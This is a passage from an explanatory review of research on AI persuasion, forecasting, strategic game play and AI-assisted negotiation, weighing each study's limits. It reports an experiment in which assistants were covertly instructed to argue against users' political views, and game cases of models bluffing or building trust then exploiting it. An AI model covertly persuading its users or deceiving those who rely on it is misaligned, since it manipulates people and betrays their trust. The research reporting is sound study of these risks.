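Chatbots can also be more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a 100-point scale. It beat 19 professional canvassers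 from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, and limited one version to human length and pace. That version did no better than these debaters, but the unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Conversations with more factual claims also changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The AI's advantage might be much smaller on a doorstep, where a canvasser can talk instead of type.

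The same team tested whether people would change their behaviour as well as their answers. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that won voters over in spring would keep little of that support by autumn unless it talked to them again.

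### Getting voters to listen

Persuasion experiments pay people to take part, but a campaign has to find voters who are willing to talk to a chatbot. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated the full cost of doing this:

Cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds

Each conversation cost $3.68 when the researchers recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, $2.64 when they also offered $1 for taking part, and $2.39 when they used the survey platform Prolific. If one conversation in 20 wins a lasting supporter, each supporter costs between $48 and $74. A video advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewer, but the researchers assumed that it would persuade one viewer in 2,000, which makes $100 per supporter.

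Chatbots look cheaper only because the researchers assumed that, in real life, chatbots would keep all of their measured effect and advertisements would keep 1% of theirs. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per supporter. Advertisements would be cheaper than chatbots if they kept more than about 2% of their effect.

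Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a person who chooses to talk to a chatbot is paying attention and a person waiting for a video to start may not be. But a conversation costs roughly 50 to 75 times as much as a viewing, and the newer chatbots have only about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video.

Getting many people to talk to a chatbot is also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer on Meta's platforms, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

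A company that runs a popular chatbot would not need to pay for people's attention. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other people used an unmodified assistant for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

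The covert campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The effect on a broader measure based on three questions was tiny and barely statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, but the researchers measured this immediately afterwards, and most of the effect would probably fade.

The assistant delivered its covert message about basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded, so rarity was not the only problem. A passing remark in a chat about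 household bills is evidently much less persuasive than a real argument. Users of the modified assistant also found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Who planned these campaigns?

People made the strategic decisions in all of these experiments. Researchers or debaters picked the issues, and the researchers decided whom the AI would talk to and when. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views about it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. Five weeks into the covert campaign, only a third of the target group had encountered the message, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's assistant. The share then rose to 60%.

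Like most survey experiments, these tests also left out opponents' replies. If a rival campaigned against the cut in farm subsidies, the finance minister might do better to stop talking about farms and spend the money on pensioners in marginal seats. Even if a chatbot won every argument about subsidies, the government could still lose the election over hospitals. Models are fairly good at predicting which messages work, and those predictions would help with such decisions but would not settle them.

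In a direct test, researchers would give models and experienced campaign managers the same budget, polling and list of voters, and ask each to write a plan. The researchers would then carry out the plans in randomly chosen districts and survey voters before and after. Measuring changes in opinion would require far fewer contests than measuring changes in who wins. None of these persuasion experiments ran a test like this.

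### Business advice as a stand-in

The closest large test of written advice is about companies. For *EuroExec* (2026), Arnal, Denfir and colleagues had 47 experts write 413 questions based on business cases they had worked on in Europe. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should contain. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

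For 33 of the questions, the question writers also wrote an ideal answer, which other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers.

| | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, the 33 with expert answers | Quality out of 5, same 33 | Checklist met, same 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | not tested | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% |
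| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.50 | 45.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.16 | 37.8% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% |

The experts solved more than twice as many of the 33 shared questions as Fable 5. Nearly all of the gap comes from the checklists, since Fable 5's average quality mark was only 0.29 below the experts'. The experts had a large advantage on the checklists because they had written them for the questions they answered.

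The checklists were also unusually hard for language models to satisfy. The authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the items on average. This took about 30 attempts per question and would tend to favour items that models leave out of their answers. The models had no web search or other tools.

Still, the graders ranked the expert's answer first in 74% of cases and Fable 5's first in 9%. They had the checklists too, which may have influenced them, but a preference this one-sided suggests that the experts' answers really were better.

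An answer's mark can depend heavily on who grades it. In one published example, a German grocery chain is considering expanding into Italy, and its chief executive wants a one-page memo recommending one of three options. The checklist has eight items, including the political risk of job cuts, a comparison of labour costs and a breakdown of capital spending. A model recommended investing in Germany first and trying a few Italian stores. Both graders found that its answer met no more than two of the eight items, but one gave it 5 out of 5 for practicality and the other gave it 2. Across the whole benchmark, the correlation between two graders' marks for the same answer was only 0.29 for quality and 0.52 for the checklist. A single mark is therefore unreliable, though these disagreements largely average out when models are compared across all 413 questions.

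Arnal and colleagues work for Sovrano AI, which may have a commercial interest in the result, and newer models have come out since. A larger limitation is that the questions are about finance, marketing, products and general business. Each question supplies all the relevant facts, and nobody carries out the advice or tries to defeat it. The minister's adviser would have to find out the facts first, and the rebel leader would be hiding some of them. The results are reasonable evidence that models often omit things specialists consider essential, which would also matter in a policy memo, but they cannot show how often a model's political advice would fail.

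### A military planner that outscored officers

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, a preprint by Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), claims that a specialised model already plans better than senior officers. The model was trained on military doctrine, campaign histories and strategic studies. A panel of 47 senior officers rated its plans 8.42 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.89 for plans by human experts, 6.91 for Claude 2's and 6.73 for GPT-4's.

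At most, these ratings show that the panel preferred the specialised model's plans. Nobody carried out the plans against an enemy. A ten-point scale also has no fixed unit, so a half-point gap could mean that one plan would win and the other would lose, or only that one was more tidily written.

The model may also have learned what this particular panel liked. The officers who annotated its training plans matched the panel in number (47), ranks and average experience. A later stage of training rewarded the model for producing the kind of plan experts preferred. A different panel might therefore rate its plans less highly.

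Even the lead over humans is doubtful. The preprint reports that Tukey's test, a standard way to compare several averages, found the model significantly better than all the alternatives. But the test does not find a significant difference between the model and the human experts when applied to the published averages and spreads. GPT-4 and Claude 2 both date from 2023, so beating them doesn't show how the model compares with those of 2026.

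The preprint also reports that the model forecast geopolitical events 12 months ahead with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for human experts. But the test used decisions from 1945 to 2020 and the training material runs to 2026, so the model was probably trained on the outcomes. Imanov and colleagues withhold the model and its classified training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on new events. The preprint is therefore weak evidence that AI plans wars better than generals.

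### How forecasters keep score

Forecasts about the future avoid most of these problems. On the Brier score, where lower is better, an 80% forecast costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If events of this kind really happen 80% of the time, the average cost is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Claiming to be certain would cost 0.20 on average, and saying 50% would always cost 0.25. The forecaster therefore does best by being honest. For a true chance p and a forecast q:

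Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that nobody can remove, and the (q − p)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance.

ForecastBench uses this score to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It adjusts scores for question difficulty because the humans and the newest models answered different questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. For comparison, a forecaster who was always 89% sure and right 89% of the time would score about 0.10, and one who was always 91% sure and right 91% of the time would score about 0.08.

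The gap between language models and human superforecasters was closing by about 0.016 a year. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and an early version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later (lower is better). If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

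AI systems likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

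### Are the machines really level?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in disputing it, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone. Superforecasters usually do better in teams, and they usually update their forecasts as news comes in. Some of the questions about real-world events, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, also have little to do with strategy.

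A more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying people's forecasts. ForecastBench gives the systems the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none reliably beat the market price. Because the superforecasters also failed to do so, the finding casts more doubt on the test than on the AI systems.

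Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest with current human forecasts. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, which is well within the range of chance. These are the bot team's scores against the professionals, where 0 would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
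|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in these contests as evidence that humans were still ahead. That lead has disappeared, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer.

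A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, including first, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks they are close to the best humans. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

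The evidence supports rough equality between language models and human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. There is less evidence about the slow political changes that matter to a government planning for the next decade. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

### From a forecast to a decision

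Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the challenges that remain for AI. For example, a finance minister deciding whether to keep a cut in the budget needs to know whether the government will fall with the cut and whether it will fall without it. An ordinary forecast would cover only whether the government will fall by June. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because the minister can try only one of the two options.

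An accurate conditional forecast can still be bad advice. Governments whose ministers stand firm may survive more often only because ministers stand firm when their majority is safe. A model that had learned this pattern could correctly predict that such governments tend to last and still wrongly recommend standing firm as a way to save a weak government.

A good Brier score does not guarantee good decisions either. In the minister's case, standing firm is right if the chance that the rebel leader is bluffing is above 60%. Suppose the true chance is 55% and the adviser says 65%. The error adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, but the minister makes the wrong choice. If the true chance is 75% and the adviser says 95%, the error adds four times as much to the score, but the minister still chooses correctly. Forecasting contests treat every question alike, whereas a strategist most needs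 accuracy where a small error would change the decision. The minister's adviser would also have no market price to copy, since nobody runs a prediction market on whether one rebel leader is bluffing.

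## Does skill at simple strategic games carry over to political strategy?

Researchers know much more about how language models play simple games than about how well they would advise a finance minister, because a game produces a score within minutes. Those scores help to predict political skill only if skill at the games carries over to politics, which is known as transfer.

### When cooperation pays

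Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

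Repetition changes the calculation, because a player who cheats today may pay for it tomorrow. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player's first defection and never cooperates again, a strategy called grim trigger. Let δ be the weight on the next round compared with this one, such as the chance that there will be a next round. The total value of each course of action is:

Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

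Defect from the start: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means:

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

A player who cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is one half, all the later rounds together are worth as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

| Chance that the game ends after each round | δ | Value of always cooperating | Value of defecting from the start |
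|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |

The threshold is higher if the partner forgives. Against tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 points and 0 in turn, so always cooperating is better only if δ is above two-thirds. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Each can then expect a defection in the last round whatever happens earlier, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

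### How language models play

Payne and Alloui-Cros used these payoffs and ending probabilities in the seven tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Most tournaments began with ten simple programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model, with two copies of each. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The models gave a reason for each of their nearly 32,000 moves.

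Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but in only 2% when the chance was 75%. This adaptation to a shorter future is consistent with game theory, and in the 75% condition Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% of its moves in that condition and died out. It explained one move by writing that cooperating "could foster trust", although the game would probably end after that round.

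Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models are highly competitive, partly because they almost never died out, but survival was easy. A strategy with two copies normally kept both if its score was between about 13% below and 12% above the average. When the chance of ending was 25%, even a program that moved at random survived. In the tournament with the same two models and a 10% chance of ending, the clear winner was a short program that guesses which of four strategies its opponent is using. It grew from 2 copies to 7, while GPT-4o-mini grew to 3 and Gemini stayed at 2. Each tournament ran only once.

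*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested five older models on six families of two-player games, 1,224 games in all. The strongest model, GPT-4, did well in prisoner's dilemmas, where it never cooperated again after its partner defected once. This was not a mistake, because the players knew the game would last ten rounds.

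GPT-4 had more trouble with a coordination game. The players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other option reverses those scores. Two coalition parties face a similar problem when each wants its own project in the budget. People often solve it by taking turns. When its partner took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and averaged 5 points a round. It would have averaged 8.5 if it had taken turns too.

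GPT-4 could predict, at least from the fifth round, that its partner would alternate, but it did not act on the prediction. When Akata and colleagues told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns. They then had 195 people play against GPT-4, who coordinated with it more often and scored higher when it had this instruction, though their scores did not improve in the prisoner's dilemma.

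Newer models also have gaps in their play. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The answers show how the model would fare against any opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 played the same way whether the chance of the game ending was 1% or 50%. When the players knew a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one. In the main experiment, the models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so these results may understate what they could work out with more room to reason.

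Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues held between the five models' strategies. It punishes a defection once, then cooperates again after a round in which both sides defect. An opponent that always defects would alternately score 5 and 1, averaging 3, while Claude would average 0.5. If there is any chance of the game ending, that opponent does slightly better than one that cooperates, because the 5 comes first. Claude won because none of the other models tried always defecting, but a politician known for forgiving people could not assume that rivals would hold back in the same way.

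### A game the models had not seen

The prisoner's dilemma is in many textbooks, so a model may simply remember how to play it. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a contest that avoids this problem because the program that runs the game is private and every match has a new map. Two models try to destroy each other's base on a grid that is mostly hidden from them. They can attack with tanks, or they can collect uranium, build a missile silo, find the enemy base and launch a nuclear weapon. They can also send messages and propose ceasefires, peace or surrender.

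The contest involved 15 models and 54 matches. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches and Grok 4.3 lost all four of its matches. The order in between is uncertain, since each model played only 3 to 15 matches and they faced different opponents. The models evidently learned most of the rules from the prompt, since the game engine rejected only 5.6% of their actions as illegal. About 58% of those errors came from losing track of the hidden board, for example by giving orders to a unit that no longer existed.

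However, a game with unfamiliar rules can still use familiar ideas. The training data contain plenty of advice about strategy games, such as scouting early and building up an economy, and Ricci discloses that the prompt included two similar tactical hints. The models refused 43 of 46 ceasefires, which was sensible because a ceasefire stopped the tanks but not a nuclear launch. But they also refused nearly every offer of peace and every demand for surrender, so they may not have understood what made the ceasefires dangerous.

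In one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 units of uranium, one short of the amount needed for a launch, but claimed to have 25 and demanded a draw. GLM 5.2, which had 11, treated the claim as true and accepted. Ricci presents this as the contest's only case of successful deterrence through talk, but the bluff looks like poor strategy. DeepSeek had a working silo and had found the enemy base, so it was probably a turn or two from a win worth three points, while the draw was worth one.

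### What might carry over

Anticipating an opponent is useful in almost any contest, and in very different games models seem to have a similar weakness in using the information they have. GPT-4 predicted its partner's moves but didn't act on the predictions. In the study by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, the models' internal states usually contained enough information for better play than the models managed. If the weakness is general, the same remedy may work in political strategy. Requiring a model to forecast a rebel leader's reaction before it recommends anything applies the idea that got GPT-4 to take turns.

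GPT-5's choice in the ten-round game also resembles GPT-5.2's nuclear strike on the last turn of one of Payne's crises, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Skill carrying over from simple games would produce similarities like this, but the comparison involves two different models and only one notable example from the crises.

Payne's two studies offer weaker support than they first appear to. In both, OpenAI's model was trusting and did worse as a result. But GPT-4o-mini became more cooperative when the game was likely to end sooner, whereas GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline. Anthropic's model was the most forgiving player in the earlier tournaments, but its successor built up trust in the simulated crises and then exploited it. The studies used different models, so differences in training may explain these changes. Even a consistent style would be evidence of disposition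 rather than skill, because a model can be ruthless in every game and still play badly.

Games may also help models predict how people behave. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce how often groups of people cooperate in several games. The researchers also registered predictions for versions of the games outside the range that earlier experiments covered. These predictions will be a better test once people have played those versions.

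The most direct evidence would come from training a model on games and testing it on something else. Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SPIRAL*, where a small model learned simple competitive games, including a two-player form of poker, by playing against itself. Its scores in mathematics and general reasoning improved. Practice at games can therefore teach a model something more widely useful, but the result is not evidence about politics, because mathematics problems have definite answers and no opponent.

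### What might not

A small change to the prompt can change a model's strategy. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", three of the five models began to defect almost all the time, although the prompt had already told them that their reward was their total points. Defecting this often earns fewer points than cooperating in a long game against a partner that retaliates. Telling the models to "be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally, but that instruction changes the goal, and a good assistant would follow it.

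GPT-4's habits, including bad ones, carried over between different descriptions of the same game. When Akata and colleagues renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and recast the game as a cooking competition or a joint project, GPT-4 remained unforgiving and still failed to take turns.

However, the effect of a prompt may not carry over from a game to a crisis. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) had 17 open models choose between splitting €40 equally with another player and keeping €32 of it. The models chose the equal split 91% of the time when the prompt described them as fair and cooperative, and 17% of the time when it described them as ruthless. But in the wargame about Taiwan, telling models that their team consisted of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The two studies did not test the same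 models, but anyone who had seen only the results of the money game would have expected a large effect in the wargame.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory cannot explain their results, because a random ending and unfamiliar opponents leave no correct answer to look up. That rules out memorised moves, but the models could still have memorised the principle that a short future favours defection, which is in the same textbooks as the game. Pal and colleagues let strategies depend on the last two rounds instead of one, a problem that far fewer publications cover. In the basic game with no fixed end, all five models had produced strategies that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and that no opponent can profitably exploit. With two rounds of memory, only Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did.

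Rankings also depend on details of the task. GPT-4o-mini did modestly well when the game had a 10% chance of ending but lost when the chance was 75%. Deadlines similarly reversed GPT-5.2's results in the nuclear crises. GPT-5 did better than business students when negotiating only a price but not when negotiating seven issues, though its role may explain part of the difference. In Diplomacy, a more aggressive prompt could turn a weak player into a strong one. A ranking that changes between similar games is unlikely to hold in a cabinet crisis.

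### Working out which game it is

In every experiment described so far in this section, the researchers told the model who was playing, what moves were possible and what counted as success. The finance minister's adviser has to work these out, and a mistake can turn good advice into bad. The table compares the prisoner's dilemma with the dispute over farm subsidies, using the minister's values from earlier:

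| What happens | Player's points in the prisoner's dilemma | Minister's value in the subsidy dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other side gives way | 5 | 10 |
| Both sides compromise | 3 | 8 |
| Neither side gives way | 1 | 0 |
| Only the player, or the minister, gives way | 0 | 6 |

The two columns differ in the order of the bottom two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain the other side will defect should defect too. In the second game, which game theorists call chicken, a minister who is certain the rebel leader will carry out the threat should give way, because 6 is better than the fall of the government. An adviser that had learned from the prisoner's dilemma to always answer defection with defection would bring down the government.

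Yet if the minister would rather lose office than be seen to surrender, the values in the bottom two rows swap and the dispute becomes a prisoner's dilemma. These preferences aren't given in advance, as they would be in a game with written rules, so the adviser has to find them out by questioning the minister, and the minister may not know them either.

It is just as uncertain whether success means outscoring each opponent or earning the most points overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, yet it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments on total points. A player that always defects never scores less than its opponent but may earn very few points. The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes about 10,000 games between more than 100 models and finds that models that defected more did not reliably win more. A minister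 similarly has to decide whether the aim is to defeat the rebel leader or to get a good budget.

The dispute may also involve players nobody has listed. An opposition party could offer to vote for the budget in return for an early election, and the minister's own deputy could be talking to the rebels. Noticing such possibilities is a large part of a political strategist's work, but a game that lists the players and moves in advance cannot test this skill.

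### What happens with human players

Research on people gives little reason to expect broad transfer. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies of children who learned chess. The children improved modestly in mathematics and less in reading. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the extra attention and excitement may have helped more than the chess.

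Economists have tested whether chess players' habit of looking ahead carries over to the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game and take the larger share of a pot, or pass and let the pot grow. Backward induction implies that the first player should stop immediately, though both players do better if they pass for a while. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found that every grandmaster who moved first stopped immediately. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2011) found that world-class players almost never stopped immediately, and found no systematic link between their choices and their performance in a game of pure calculation.

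The disagreement may have less to do with calculating ability than with what the players expected of each other. A grandmaster who expects the other player to pass has good reason to pass too. So even in a game with two moves, skill at looking ahead is not enough to decide what to do, because judging the other player is a separate problem. Language models may organise their skills differently from people, but the chess studies are a reason not to assume that skills transfer.

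### Tasks with no quick answer

Models may also improve faster at games than at politics. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best when a program can check those results automatically. A program can check who won a match, but not whether it was good advice to stand firm against a coalition partner.

The evaluation organisation METR found that models do worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding, though they continue to improve rapidly in some areas, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that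 models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Neither of METR's tasks is political, and not every political task is open-ended. Political forecasts can be checked after the event, and AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The weakness is more likely to affect the parts of strategy that are not scored, such as noticing an unlisted player or inventing a compromise. If so, models could improve quickly at both games and forecasting while their strategic advice improved much more slowly. Better advice might also be slow to change how governments work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve.

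### A test of transfer

Five models appear in both Ricci's game contest and EuroExec, a test of business advice. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 take the top two places in each, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With only five models, chance alone would produce agreement at least that close about one time in twelve.

Even a firm correlation would not establish transfer, because a generally capable model tends to do well at everything. Researchers can remove the part of the correlation that general ability explains:

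Adjusted correlation = (r_GP − r_GA × r_PA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_PA²)]

Suppose models' scores on strategic games and on political cases correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with scores on tests of general ability that involve no opponent, such as science questions. After adjusting for general ability, the correlation between games and political cases is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. A model's game score would then add little to what its general ability already predicts about its political score. Detecting an adjusted correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 models, and more if many of them were closely related.

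The games should include some that reward coordination, some with hidden information and some with several players. For the political cases, each model would receive a file on an ongoing dispute, such as a strike or a vote on a treaty, but no list of players or options. The model would name the people and groups likely to matter and the moves they might make, and give a probability for each. Months later, judges who do not know which model wrote which answer would compare the answers with what happened. Scoring the probabilities would stop a model from doing well by listing every possibility.

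This would test how well models understand a political situation, but not the quality of their advice, since nobody would act on it. Testing advice requires many small contests with similar aims, such as residents' groups that want their council to build a road crossing. Comparing 30 models this way would be very expensive, because even with 40 groups per model, each model's success rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points if half the groups succeed. That is too large to detect most differences between models.

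It would be cheaper to train one copy of a model on a wide range of games and another copy on an equal amount of mathematics. Researchers would then randomly assign each residents' group to get advice from one of the copies. With about 385 groups per copy, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. Because the copies would differ only in what they were trained on, a clear advantage for the game-trained copy would be good evidence that games teach something useful in politics that mathematics doesn't.

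## Does AI assistance make people better strategists and negotiators?

A model's own scores at games or forecasting don't show how much it helps people, because that also depends on how they use it. A residents' group campaigning for a road crossing could have an excellent AI adviser and still fail if its members ask the wrong question, leave out something the adviser needs to know, or reject good advice because it sounds odd.

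The finance minister's AI adviser faces the same obstacles. It can't account for a private promise to the farmers' union if the minister never mentions it. If the minister has already vowed on television to stand firm and the adviser recommends giving way to the rebels, the minister may ask someone else for advice.

### An advisor, a coach and a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* provides the most detailed comparison of different kinds of help. In this experiment, groups of three bargained with help from an AI advisor, coach or delegate. They traded coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to each player, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn, one player offered a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software chose one of them at random. Each game lasted nine turns.

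Suppose Anna values a red chip at 10 cents and a green one at 50, while Ben values red at 40 cents and green at 30. If Anna swaps three reds for three of Ben's greens, she gains $1.20 and he gains 30 cents. If she gives seven reds for the three greens, she gains 80 cents and he gains $1.90, so their combined gain is $1.20 larger than with the even swap. People tend to propose small, even swaps, and in earlier games without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain. When an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played all three positions in simulations, it achieved 59.5%.

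In the experiment, the same AI provided all three kinds of help, and players decided on every turn whether to use it.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Suggests a move, which the player can change | Comments on the player's draft | Moves for the player, who cannot veto it |
| Change in the group's gain, compared with games without AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
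| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Average joint gain from accepted offers made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average joint gain from accepted offers made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The delegate's 8.4 points, measured as a percentage of the largest possible gain, are promising but tentative. The p-value of 0.033 would normally count as statistically significant, but it rises to 0.10 after a correction for testing three forms of help. The researchers randomized the order of the three forms of help, but the groups without AI came from an earlier study, so unmeasured differences between players may also have affected the comparison with those groups.

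The 8.4-point figure also seems too high because the agent playing alone beat people by only 5.8 points, and players in the delegate games still made about half of the offers themselves. People and AI together could do better than either alone, but chance is a simpler explanation.

The researchers argue that people often ignored the coach's suggestions. Only 30.5% of users changed their offer after it commented, and when it commented on a decision to accept or decline, they kept their original decision 96% of the time. But people who asked the advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time, and the accepted offers made with the advisor's help were worth almost as much as the delegate's.

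Most of the gap between the advisor and delegate games came from offers people made without help, which were worth 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the advisor games. The researchers suggest that the delegate's bolder trades improved the whole market. Players may also have kept the turns when they saw a good trade and delegated the hard ones.

Time pressure probably also made the advisor less useful. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took about ten seconds to respond. The delegate could then move immediately, while players using the advisor still had to read its suggestion and decide. Someone with more time, such as a minister studying a memo over a weekend, might make much better use of the advice.

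Most players preferred to keep control anyway. One liked the advisor because "I still have full control". Politicians have an even stronger reason to keep control, because voters will blame them for a bad budget deal, whoever negotiated it.

### Preparing for a negotiation

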